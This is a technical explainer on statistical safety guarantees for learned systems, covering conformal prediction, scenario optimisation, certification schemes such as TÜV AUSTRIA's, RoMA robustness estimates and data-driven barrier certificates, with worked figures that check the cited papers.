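A new trajectory then stays within the threshold distance of its predicted path with probability at least 1 − ε, because its score comes from the same distribution as the K others and so is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the order. With K = 100 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, and the new score is no larger than that with probability at least 96/101, or just over 95 per cent. With the same ε and fewer than 19 scores, the position in step 3 would be greater than K, and only an infinite threshold would be valid.

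This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may be too low. With 100 scores, the true coverage falls below 95 per cent for 43.6 per cent of calibration sets, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*.

A score is extreme if it is in the top 5 per cent of the whole distribution. The threshold is the fifth largest of the 100 scores, so it is too low exactly when at most four of them are extreme. The binomial formula gives this a probability of 43.6 per cent.

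To be confident about the particular calibration set in use, the engineer has to choose a higher score as the threshold. The second largest is too low only when at most one of the 100 scores is in the top 5 per cent of the score distribution, which has probability 3.7 per cent. This threshold therefore covers at least 95 per cent of new trajectories with more than 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this training-conditional coverage. The smallest calibration set that can provide it at these levels has 59 trajectories, with the largest score as the threshold. A tester needs the same number of runs without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is at most 5 per cent.

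### Reachable sets from data

Huang and colleagues use this stricter threshold to enclose the states a system is likely to reach at each step up to a horizon, without knowing the system's equations or any limit on the noise. They fit a linear model to training trajectories. For each calibration trajectory, they run the model from the true starting state with the true inputs and record the prediction error at each step. They divide each error by the typical error at that step and take the largest result as the trajectory's score.

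The reachable set for a step contains every state the model predicts for any allowed start and inputs, along with a margin around them equal to the threshold times the typical error at that step. One score covers the whole trajectory, so a longer horizon doesn't require more calibration data.

A test of the method used a linear system with five state variables, with 1,000 repetitions of 100 calibration trajectories each. With the stricter threshold, the scores' coverage fell below 95 per cent in 3.7 per cent of repetitions, compared with 44.2 per cent for the ordinary threshold. The stricter threshold also made the final set 27 per cent larger in volume, but this difference shrank to 6 per cent with 1,000 calibration trajectories and 3 per cent with 5,000.

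An older method, which encloses every model consistent with the data and a known noise limit, produced sets 2.6 times as large as the conformal sets for one kind of noise and tens of millions of times as large for another. This is partly because the older method's sets must cover every possible noise sequence, while the conformal sets may miss 5 per cent of trajectories.

The conformal sets aren't especially tight either. They contained nearly all test trajectories because the model's predictions already span every allowed start and input. Calibrating on the states directly gave sets about one sixth the size, but these lost coverage when the controller changed.

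### Convex scenario optimisation

So far, the data used to certify a set have been separate from the data used to shape it. Scenario optimisation uses the same samples for both. Suppose an engineer draws the smallest ellipse that contains the end points of N random trajectories. No sample lies outside the ellipse, but this doesn't count as a test with zero failures, because the engineer chose the ellipse to contain every sample.

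The theory corrects for this by counting the adjustable numbers d in the problem. An ellipse has five: two for its centre and three for its shape. If the problem is convex, at most d of the samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The risk bound is the solution of

Σ (j = 0 to d−1) C(N, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(N−j) = β

which is the binomial formula for a test with d − 1 failures. So an ellipse fitted to 1,000 samples has the same bound as a fixed ellipse that four of 1,000 fresh samples missed.

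A single freak trajectory can make the ellipse much larger. The engineer may therefore discard k samples that hold the boundary out and fit the ellipse again, but has to pay for this in the bound. The sum now runs up to k + d − 1, and a factor C(k + d − 1, k) multiplies it, because the engineer could choose which samples to drop. For 1,000 samples at 95 per cent confidence, the risk bounds are:

| Adjustable numbers | No samples discarded | Three discarded |
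|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0077 |
| 5 | 0.0091 | 0.019 |

The number of state variables matters again here, because it affects how many numbers the engineer has to adjust. An ellipsoid around the quadrotor's 12 state variables has 90 of them, which raises the bound with no discards to about 0.105. (Newer bounds count the samples that actually determine the result, which makes the theory usable for neural networks.)

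### How the three methods are related

The first row of the table repeats the figures for an ordinary test with no failures and with three. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that conformal prediction fits the same pattern. Its threshold solves a scenario problem with one adjustable number, which must be the smallest value at least as large as every score left after discarding the k largest. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the link in the other direction and interprets the samples a designer discards as exceptions allowed by the guarantee.

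*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares both methods with the holdout method, which applies the binomial test to a finished reachable set. If 1,000 fresh trajectories all stay inside the set, the holdout method bounds the failure rate at 0.0030 with 95 per cent confidence, as before. Conformal prediction requires the engineer to fix the number of scores above the threshold before seeing any data. If the engineer instead takes this number from the test, the guarantee has to hold for every possible number from 0 to K.

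Dietrich and colleagues ensure this by dividing β by K + 1, which raises the bound in this example to 0.0099. The holdout method doesn't need the correction, because the set stays fixed and the binomial bound is already valid for every count. Conformal prediction moves the edge of the set to one of the observed scores.

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) names three papers from 2024 that misread conformal guarantees as safety guarantees, one of which chose its levels after seeing the data. It considers scores that are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Conformal prediction then returns either {0}, which predicts no failure, or {0, 1}, which is always right but useless. If the system fails more often than the chosen limit, the method still meets its guarantee by returning {0, 1} often enough.

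Coppola and Mazo conclude that such a guarantee doesn't estimate the failure rate, and that safety tests should use binomial intervals. The method can still serve as a pass-or-fail test if the tester fixes everything in advance. For example, if a system passes with at most three failures in 1,000 runs, one with a failure rate above 0.0077 will pass at most 5 per cent of the time.

For their experiments, Dietrich and colleagues fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated states of a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system that can behave chaotically, using β = 10⁻⁹. They then compared the holdout method with the corrected conformal bound, averaging over 50 trials:

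| Fresh samples | Holdout ε | Conformal ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The correction loosened the conformal bound by 24 per cent with 1,500 samples and by 15 per cent with 15,000, but the sets hardly differed in size.

They also prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation produce identical sets when their parameters match, but their formula for the matching ε is hard to use. For 1,000 samples at 95 per cent confidence, it gives an ε of about 0.00017, which is too small for 1,000 scores to give a finite conformal threshold. They report that solving the matching conditions is numerically unstable, and instead compare the two methods on large samples. With 72,347 samples and ε = 0.05, scenario optimisation discarded 3,231 samples, and the two sets were nearly the same. With 1,047 samples, it discarded only six and reduced the area of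 the original ellipse by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2.

They recommend the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, or scenario optimisation to find the set and its guarantee together. They consider conformal prediction useful for repairing a poor set, but when the engineer needs confidence in the particular set, they recommend scenario optimisation with one adjustable number because it needs fewer samples.

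The advice about the holdout method is sound for anyone with a finished system to test. The preference for scenario optimisation over conformal prediction depends more on how they set up the comparison. With 1,047 samples, they chose the conformal threshold for 95 per cent coverage on average, which leaves 51 samples outside the set and guarantees only about 90 per cent coverage for that particular set. The scenario set guarantees 95 per cent, but they discarded only six samples because they used an approximate formula, and the exact inequality allows 15. The stricter conformal threshold that Huang and colleagues use comes from the same inequality and would also leave 15 samples outside, so the two methods would give the same set from the same data.

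## Certification schemes that rest on statistical tests

A developer who chooses the test cases, the pass mark and when to stop testing can make almost any system pass a binomial test. The result is more useful to a buyer or regulator if someone else makes those choices. Nessler and colleagues, one of whom works for the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, describe what an outside body would have to settle before it could issue a certificate.

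### The TÜV AUSTRIA scheme

They ask for three things:

1. a description of the application domain, precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it
2. minimum performance requirements that follow from a risk analysis
3. a test of the finished model on independent random cases from that domain

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible street scene, so the description is a procedure for collecting one random case at a time. For a medical system, it would specify the X-ray machine, how staff position the patient, and which patients are included. Engineers who know the field but did not work on the product should all understand it the same way. Nessler and colleagues give the example of how often a kitchen knife fails to cut a vegetable when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The rate would probably differ in a restaurant, or in a household in China.

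Classical risk analysis takes the failure rate of each part as given. For a learned model, Nessler and colleagues instead start from the harm that people would accept and use it to set a target failure rate. Suppose the analysis allows a car to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. By the binomial bound, the model passes at 95 per cent confidence if it misses none of 2,995 randomly chosen pedestrians, or only one of about 4,740.

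The test cases have to be new, because the result is worthless if the developers know anything about them, even if that knowledge is only in an engineer's head. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject an official, fixed test set. They argue that once a certificate has commercial value, nobody could rule out that the test set had been used in training. They are equally firm that regulators should not restrict the training data. Developers may choose and distort it however they like, because a representative training set doesn't guarantee a fair or accurate model, and only testing the finished model can show whether it is fair or accurate.

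Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose a similar scheme for aircraft, in which a separate quality team keeps a certification set from the developers. This protects less well if the team reuses the set for several versions, because the developers learn a little about it from each pass or fail.

A developer who keeps submitting models can eventually pass by chance, even if each model is tested on a fresh sample. If every model misses slightly more than one pedestrian in 1,000, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. After 20 submissions, the chance that at least one has passed is 64 per cent. A certification body therefore has to account for the number of attempts, for example by dividing the allowed error probability β among them.

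The company's commercial service covers much more than this test. Its catalogue goes back to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a white paper in which TÜV AUSTRIA and the university in Linz promised to make the requirements public. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the public still had no access to the catalogue, so other auditors could not certify anything with it. TÜV AUSTRIA says that its audit includes ethics and data protection, and that certification takes three to four months from the order. It says a monitoring audit follows every year and re-certification after three years. By Nessler and colleagues' reasoning, the statistical part of such a certificate applies only to the version that the auditors tested. They write that any later change may make the model better or worse, and that only a new test can show which.

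### Does learning make statistics unavoidable?

Nessler and colleagues want statistical tests because nobody can predict what a large model has learned, which they attribute to how it is trained. Programmers who write a function by hand encode what they know and can ideally prove that the code is correct. Training instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers to fit examples, and slightly different starting values can lead to a very different model. The model may work on three or four inputs and fail on another that lies between them. Good behaviour on examples is therefore evidence about other inputs only if the examples are a random sample, in which case it limits how common failures can be.

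Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) draw the same contrast in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault. Unlike classical software, whose instructions determine what it does, a learned component gets its behavior from data.

A verifier can prove properties of a finished network even if its training was unpredictable. The greater obstacle to proof is often that no one has a formula for the requirement. For example, there is no formula for whether an image shows a pedestrian, so the only way to check a network's answers is to collect images and have people look at them, even if the network is small enough to verify completely.

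Nessler and colleagues also name cases that their test can't settle. An attacker chooses inputs that random sampling would practically never produce, so a good score is weak evidence that a system can resist attacks. The researchers call shifts between test conditions and conditions in use an unsolved problem for certification. A system that keeps learning after release can also change in ways that no earlier test could reveal.

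### Operational design domains

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work. Durand and colleagues define it as a complete list of those conditions with their expected proportions, such as how often an aircraft will land in rain, at night, or on each type of runway.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a program that tells cats from dogs to show why the proportions matter. The program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its maker promises a German customer 90 per cent accuracy. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each test it on 1,000 pictures.

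| | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 900 | 100 | 94% |
| The other tester | 100 | 900 | 86% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 571 | 429 | 90.7% |

One tester would accept the program and the other would reject it, even though both measured correctly. The program's accuracy is 85 per cent plus a tenth of the percentage of pictures that show cats, so the promise holds only when at least half of the pictures show cats.

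As Wiesbrock notes, both testers could have reached 90.7 per cent by weighting their results according to the real mix. Weighting corrects the average, but with only 100 dogs the estimate is less precise. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. Even 1,000 representative pictures would not prove the maker's promise, because 907 correct answers give a binomial lower bound of only about 89 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Raising that bound to 90 per cent would take nearly 5,000 pictures, assuming the expected number of errors.

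A single number describes the mix of cats and dogs. A realistic domain has many conditions that depend on one another, and a table with a probability for every combination soon becomes unmanageable, because ten conditions with four options each have more than a million combinations. Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things the system may encounter, their properties and their relations. Engineers add the overall probability of each option, such as how often it snows, and use functions to describe dependencies, such as the fact that it is usually warmer in summer. An algorithm then fills in the rest of the probability distribution.

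Testers can use the distribution to draw representative cases, calculate how many they need, and reweight the results of earlier tests. Wiesbrock's main example is a driverless train that has to detect obstacles. The model for this example covers the weather, track, signals and roads that cross the line, among other things.

This makes the definition of the domain explicit enough for a customer and a tester to argue about, but it also brings back a model, which random testing was supposed to avoid. If the engineers underestimate how often it snows, the test cases will contain too little snow, and the bound will hold only for a milder climate than the real one. Nessler and colleagues insist on real-world data for a related reason, since simulated cases usually differ at least slightly from real ones.

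### How RoMA estimates rare failures

If failures are very rare, a tester may need far more runs than anyone can afford to see even one. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, try to get around this by recording how close the network comes to failing. Their tool estimates how often small random disturbances, such as those from a scratched lens, make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. It doesn't need access to the network's weights. For one image, it works like this:

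1. Change the image at random, keeping every change within a fixed size, and repeat this to get, say, 1,000 variants.
2. Run the network on each variant and record the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they don't, replace each score x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to make the result as bell-shaped as possible, and test again. (For λ = 0, the formula becomes ln x.) If the scores fail this test too, stop and report that the method doesn't work for this image.
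5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and read off from the normal distribution how often a score would exceed a threshold such as 60 per cent.

The replacement in step 4 is called the Box–Cox transformation, and the threshold has to go through it as well.

For one image, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, and 4.3 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. (Levy and Katz print 1.741 standard deviations, which gives 4.1 per cent but doesn't match their own inputs.) For another image, whose scores needed the transformation, the threshold was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a failure in about one variant in 10,000.

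A binomial bound does not rely on a bell curve. With 1,000 variants, the number Levy and Katz use in their main experiments, it can't put the failure rate below 0.30 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if no variant fails. RoMA can report a rate 30 times lower from the same number of runs because it assumes that the bell curve continues beyond the highest score in the sample.

That assumption can be false even when the data show no sign of it. Suppose one variant in 1,000 makes the network confidently wrong for some reason that doesn't affect the others. A sample of 1,000 variants has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of these. The sampled scores may then fit a bell curve, and RoMA might report a failure rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. The binomial bound of 0.30 per cent would still be correct.

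Levy and Katz rely on the normality test to keep the method sound. But passing the test means only that it found no clear departure from a bell curve in the sample, and the sample contains few scores, or none, from the region that matters. RoMA also reports a single estimate, without a confidence level for the error in the mean and standard deviation. It's better to think of its result as an estimate that may be very good than as a bound. (Its agreement with exact counts on small networks supports this view.)

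Only 1,282 of the 10,000 small images in the CIFAR-10 test set gave normally distributed scores without the transformation. With it, RoMA produced a result for 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. The estimated failure rate varied between categories, from 0.6 per cent for trucks to 2.9 per cent for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that certifiers could set a separate limit for each category, for example by requiring a system that reads traffic signs to be more reliable for stop signs than for parking signs.

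### From one image to a whole category

A RoMA score measures a network's robustness around one image. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend the score to a category, such as airplanes, by averaging the scores of a sample of its images. They tested a network on 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The averages ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for airplanes.

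Levy and colleagues then used Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that an average was wrong by more than five percentage points, and obtained less than 0.16 per cent for every category. This figure is questionable because the inequality requires limits that no score can fall outside, and they calculated theirs from the sample, as five standard deviations on either side of the mean. The only limits known in advance are 0 and 1. With these, the inequality guarantees only that an average over 100 images has at most a 61 per cent chance of being more than five points too high, and reducing this to 0.16 per cent would take nearly 1,300 images. The margin also accounts only for the choice of images, not for errors in the individual RoMA scores.

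The gRoMA score measures how stable a network's correct answers are, because gRoMA tests only images that the network classifies correctly before they are perturbed. This network scored 99.9 per cent even though it got 6.3 per cent of ordinary test images wrong. A certificate that used the score would therefore need a separate test of accuracy.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage regulatory procedure based on these tools. First, an authority publicly decides how often the system may fail and what range of disturbances it must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA to test whether the system meets that limit. Levy and Perl separate the stages because setting the limit is a value judgement that engineers have no special right to make. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates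 in exchange for faster travel.

Their notation is confusing. They write δ for the acceptable failure rate, which is the risk bound ε in a binomial test, and use ε for the range of disturbances. When they describe RoMA, they also use δ for the confidence threshold, so δ is one in a billion in one place and could be 60 per cent in another.

Their case study is an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The authority allows one failure in a billion hours of operation, a figure borrowed from aviation, and divides this budget among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. Each type of disturbance counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

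Σ (frequency of the disturbance × failure rate when it occurs) ≤ 10⁻⁹

For example, if glare occurs in one hour in 100, scratches matter in one hour in 1,000 and noise is always present, the limits could be 4 × 10⁻⁸ for glare, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for scratches and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for noise. (These numbers are illustrative, since Levy and Perl give none.) The developer would then simulate the disturbances on a sample of correctly classified images, run RoMA on each, average the results and add a Hoeffding margin. If the total stays within the budget, the brake is certified. If it doesn't, the developer can see which disturbance caused the excess and retrain the network for it.

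Levy and Perl describe this procedure but did not carry it out on a real brake, and probably nobody could, because it needs too many images. They say that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, with scores between 0 and 1, the required sample is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if every image gets a perfect score. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. A binomial test would need 4.6 billion runs without a failure, which is also out of reach on the road but is 500 million times smaller than the Hoeffding sample.

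The units also differ, because the budget is per hour and RoMA estimates a rate per disturbed image. The procedure doesn't convert one into the other. Because gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly, a pedestrian the network misses in perfect visibility would not count against the certificate.

None of this affects the idea of the first stage, which would work equally well with a binomial test and a less ambitious limit.

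Levy and Perl acknowledge several other weaknesses. Industry hasn't adopted the tools, and they lack the decades of testing that aviation standards have had. An authority may choose a range of disturbances that leaves out the real dangers. Random sampling may miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly. The certificate doesn't cover malicious attacks, fairness or conditions outside the agreed range. There is also always some chance that the true failure rate is above the limit.

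They also discuss what to do when the scores don't follow a bell curve, as often happens when random typing errors disturb a language model's input. One of their suggestions is to narrow the range of disturbances until the scores fit, and to state which part remains uncertified. This is hard to reconcile with the first stage, where the authority was supposed to choose the range according to what the system will meet in use. The choice would instead depend on where the statistical method works.

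### Certifying language models over prompts

Chatbots are hard to certify under Nessler and colleagues' scheme because users decide what to type and can keep trying until they get the answer they want. Nessler and colleagues think it's possible to test the responses to typical first prompts, but nearly impossible to predict what a determined user will eventually get the system to say.

Testing typical prompts still requires a distribution to draw them from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing one. The tester represents possible situations as a graph. Its nodes might be objects in a traffic scene or questions in a conversation, and its edges connect nodes that belong together. The program picks a random part of the graph, inserts it into a text template and, if the prompt needs an image, passes the text to a tool that generates one.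 Because each prompt is drawn independently, the tester can count the acceptable responses and apply the Clopper–Pearson interval.

To test a whole conversation, for instance, the program follows a random path through a graph of related harmful questions and asks the model each question in turn. The conversation counts as a failure if any of the model's responses is harmful.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on driving scenes in which a vehicle turns right in the rain. They report, with high statistical confidence, that the probability of a safe response was at most 10 per cent. This bound certifies a danger, which often takes fewer samples than certifying safety because frequent failures show up in a small sample.

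Testers can also put adversarial prompts into the graph. This answers part of Nessler and colleagues' objection, but the bound still covers only the attacks the testers thought of, in the proportions they chose, and not new ones that users invent.

### What regulators ask for

Levy and Perl argue that no major regulatory framework specifies an acceptable failure rate or a method for measuring one. Nessler and colleagues made much the same complaint about the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act. They said it required a huge amount of documentation but defined no testable level of quality. It also required representative test data without specifying that the data should be a random sample.

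The adopted Act's timetable has changed since Levy and Perl described the Act as moving into full enforcement. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until those duties start, a statistical certificate for such a system is mainly something a developer can offer customers.

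In aviation, numerical limits are much older. Durand and colleagues' account of the practice in 2023 shows that the limit depends on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. The figure Levy and Perl emphasise, one failure in a billion hours, applies only to catastrophic failures. In Durand and colleagues' sample analysis of an aircraft that lands with the help of a camera, an error in the pitch angle is catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion approaches. Failing to detect the runway is less severe and may occur at most once in 10,000 approaches. Conventional systems monitor the learned component, which doesn't operate the controls directly.

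A binomial test at 95 per cent confidence needs about 30,000 approaches without a failure for the runway detector, which an aircraft maker could plausibly collect, compared with three billion for the pitch angle.

Approval requires more than a low failure rate. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers must trace every requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it. Durand and colleagues explain that developers can't do this for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. They add that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but wants further evidence of the model's performance. At the time, the agency's guidance for applicants covered only systems that assist people.

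The European agency and its American counterpart, the FAA, publish methods they accept for demonstrating compliance, but they do not prescribe exact methods and agree on an approach with each applicant. A manufacturer could therefore propose a statistical test for a learned component without waiting for a new law, but would have to convince the regulator that the test cases match the flights the aircraft will make.

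## Learning a certificate from trajectories with a statistical guarantee

An aircraft maker may have thousands of recorded flights but no reliable equations for how the aircraft moves. Without equations, it can't prove a certificate's step condition. But it can fit a certificate to the flights and bound the probability that the certificate fails on a new flight. This is weaker than a proof, but unlike a binomial test on the same flights, it gives the engineers a function of the state as well as a failure rate.

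### From recorded states to unseen ones

No finite set of recorded trajectories covers every state, so any guarantee needs a reason to expect unseen states to behave like the recorded ones. Samari and colleagues group the field's methods by that reason, which can be random sampling, a Lipschitz constant or known structure.

With random sampling, a new case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and some probability ε of failure always remains. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a certificate's conditions can change between neighbouring states, can remove ε.

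Very little data can be enough when the system's structure is known. Suppose an engineer knows that the benchmark system is linear but not what its coefficients are, and records three consecutive states: (1, 0), (1, 0.05) and (0.9975, 0.0975). The first step shows that one unit of x1 contributes (1, 0.05) to the next state. Subtracting this from the third state leaves (−0.0025, 0.0475), which must come from the 0.05 units of x2 in the second state, so a full unit of x2 contributes (−0.05, 0.95). These coefficients are exact, so the engineer can prove stability with the Lyapunov function x1² − x1·x2 + x2², without an ε or β in the result.

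In general, the recording must have at least as many steps as there are state variables and inputs together, and the states and inputs must vary enough for the engineer to separate their effects. A recording that starts at the equilibrium contains only zeros, so it gives no information about the system. The example also assumes measurements without noise, and noise would complicate the calculation. If the system isn't linear, three states will still fit some linear rule, and the engineer will get a proof about the wrong system.

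Another useful structure is monotonicity, which means that trajectories keep the order of their starting states. In an unheated house, a room that starts warmer never becomes colder than it would have been from a cooler start, so all other trajectories lie between those from the coldest and warmest starts.

Random sampling and Lipschitz methods need many separate runs from different starting states, so Samari and colleagues consider them mainly suitable for simulators, whereas methods based on structure can often use a single continuous run of the real system.

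### Conditions along whole trajectories

A closed loop that contains a large neural network rarely has structure to exploit in this way, so Rickard and colleagues rely on random sampling. They draw N starting states, run the system for T steps from each, and train a neural network V on the resulting trajectories. The system can be a black box, and it can be noisy, in which case each trajectory includes its own random disturbances.

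For safety, V must meet the usual start and unsafe conditions of a barrier certificate, along with a limit on how much it may rise at each step of a trajectory:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) < (lowest V on the unsafe set − highest V on the starting set)/T

To show that trajectories reach a goal, V has to fall instead. Rickard and colleagues choose a level −δ and require V to be above it everywhere outside the goal. Until a trajectory gets down to that level, V must fall at each step by more than

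(highest V on the starting set + δ)/T

With δ = 1 and a highest starting value of −0.2, V falls by more than 0.008 per step, so it gets below −1 within 100 steps, which can only happen inside the goal. The certificate for reach-while-avoid combines the two rules. V first falls to −δ and may then rise, but too slowly to reach its unsafe values within the horizon.

The conditions on the starting set, the unsafe set and the goal don't involve the dynamics, so checking them doesn't require trajectories. Rickard and colleagues evaluate V on a dense set of points, either on a grid or drawn from a fixed distribution. This doesn't prove that the conditions hold between the points. V could be negative in a small pocket of the unsafe set that the points miss, and a trajectory could then enter that pocket without violating the step condition as the software calculates it. The risk bound assumes that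 there are no such pockets.

Dense sets of points also become impractical in higher dimensions. Ten points along each axis make 100 points for two state variables and 100 million for eight. Because V is a known network and the sets are also known, existing verifiers that bound network outputs could instead prove these conditions without any information about the dynamics.

### Building a compression set during training

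Wang and colleagues describe the usual loss for a neural certificate as an average of the violations over sampled states. Rickard and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the worst trajectory. A trajectory's loss is the amount by which its worst step exceeds the allowed change in V, or zero if no step does. Violations at the dense points add to the loss.

Only a trajectory with a large loss can influence a step of this training, and most of the 1,000 trajectories never do. The algorithm keeps a list of those that do:

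1. Start from fixed initial weights and adjust them until V meets its conditions at the dense points. The list is empty.
2. Find every trajectory whose loss is at least as large as the largest loss on the list.
3. For each of these, calculate how the weights should move to reduce its loss, and compare this direction with the one for the worst trajectory on the list.
4. If the two directions conflict, meaning that they are at least 90 degrees apart, follow the new trajectory's direction and add that trajectory to the list.
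5. If none of them conflict, follow the direction for the worst trajectory already on the list.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the worst loss barely changes.

Every step that uses trajectory data takes it from a trajectory on the final list. Rerunning the algorithm on only the list, from the same initial weights, therefore repeats every step and produces the same network. This makes the list a compression set, a subset of the samples that gives the algorithm's result on the full set. Step 5 keeps the list short by leaving out trajectories that would move V in roughly the same direction as before.

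Rickard and colleagues get a reasonably small compression set as a by-product of training. Searching for the smallest one by retraining on every subset of the data is impractical, because 1,000 trajectories have far too many subsets.

They prove that the algorithm stops, but not that it finds even a local minimum. If the worst loss is still above zero, a second procedure discards the trajectories on the list, retrains on the rest, and repeats until the loss is low enough, ideally zero. The discarded trajectories still count towards the compression set because they affected which data the final network was trained on.

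### Why a small compression set means low risk

Suppose training on 1,000 trajectories yields a compression set of five. Those five alone determine the certificate, and it holds on the other 995, so the 995 are almost as good as fresh tests. If someone had picked the five in advance, a certificate with a risk above ε would have held on all the other 995 with probability at most (1 − ε)^995.

But the algorithm picked the five after seeing the data. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five trajectories from 1,000, and the set could have had any size. A cautious calculation allows for every possibility by dividing β among the N sizes from 0 to N − 1, and then among all the sets of each size. For a set of size k, ε is then the solution of

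C(N, k)·(1 − ε)^(N−k) = β/N

With k = 5, N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 0.047.

Rickard and colleagues use a sharper theorem by Campi and Garatti, in which ε solves

(β/2N)·Σ (m = k to N−1) R(m)·(1 − ε)^(m−N) + (β/6N)·Σ (m = N+1 to 4N) R(m)·(1 − ε)^(m−N) = 1

where R(m) = C(m, k)/C(N, k). For the values in this section, the first sum dominates, and the equation is very close to

C(N, k)·ε^k·(1 − ε)^(N−k) × ε = β/2N

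The left-hand side is the probability of exactly k failures in N runs at a failure rate of ε, multiplied by ε. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, the theorem gives these bounds:

| Size of the compression set | ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 0.045 |
| 305 | 0.387 |

Strictly, the theorem bounds the probability that one more trajectory would change the compression set. A trajectory that violates the certificate's conditions has positive loss. If training reached zero loss on all the trajectories it kept, adding a violating trajectory would change the compression set, so the probability of drawing one is at most ε.

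The theorem applies only to algorithms with certain properties. One of these, preference, means that if a subset doesn't reproduce the algorithm's result for a collection of trajectories, it also doesn't reproduce the result for that collection plus another trajectory. Rickard and colleagues prove that their algorithm qualifies if its initial weights don't depend on the data and the sampling never produces the same trajectory twice.

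The formula does not include the number of state variables or the number of weights. The older scenario bounds for convex problems depend on the number of adjustable parameters, so they would be useless for a network with thousands of weights. The formula's drawback is that the engineer learns ε only after training.

### What the certificate costs and what it adds

Rickard and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, and averaged the results over five repetitions. They also calculated the binomial bound from testing the property directly on the trajectories, without a certificate:

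| Problem | Certificate ε | Time | Direct test ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, reach | 0.026 | 4.4 hours | 0.011 | 2.5 s |
| Benchmark, safety | 0.044 | 2.1 hours | 0.011 | 6.0 s |
| Benchmark, reach-while-avoid | 0.035 | 4.1 hours | 0.011 | 6.0 s |
| Partly unsafe benchmark, safety | 0.387 | 9.0 hours | 0.038 | 4.4 s |
| Eight state variables, safety | 0.019 | 0.28 s | 0.011 | 2.3 s |

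The first three certificate bounds correspond to compression sets of roughly 5, 14 and 9 trajectories. Rickard and colleagues also generated fresh trajectories, and none violated the conditions of these certificates, so the true risks are probably well below the bounds.

The paper's text gives 0.01825 for the direct test on the benchmark, but its table gives 0.011. With β = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 1 − (10⁻⁵)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0114, which matches the table. Dividing β by 1,000 before applying the formula gives 0.01825, so the larger figure may be left over from an earlier version of the bound.

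The running time depends mainly on how many trajectories the algorithm has to discard. In the benchmark, trajectories move towards the unsafe set before they turn away, which makes it hard to find a V that rises slowly enough. The system with eight variables was easy by comparison, probably because its starting and unsafe sets are simple to separate. (It's also the case where the dense points deserve the most suspicion, because a training run of 0.28 seconds is unlikely to have covered eight dimensions densely.)

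Rickard and colleagues made the partly unsafe system by enlarging the unsafe region until about 1.3 per cent of trajectories entered it, so the system cannot be proved safe. Their method still returns a certificate, but its bound of 0.387 on the failure rate corresponds to a compression set of about 305 trajectories, although only about 13 in 1,000 are unsafe. The algorithm discards its whole list each time, so it presumably threw out many safe trajectories along with the unsafe ones. The direct test gives an upper bound of 0.038 on the failure rate.

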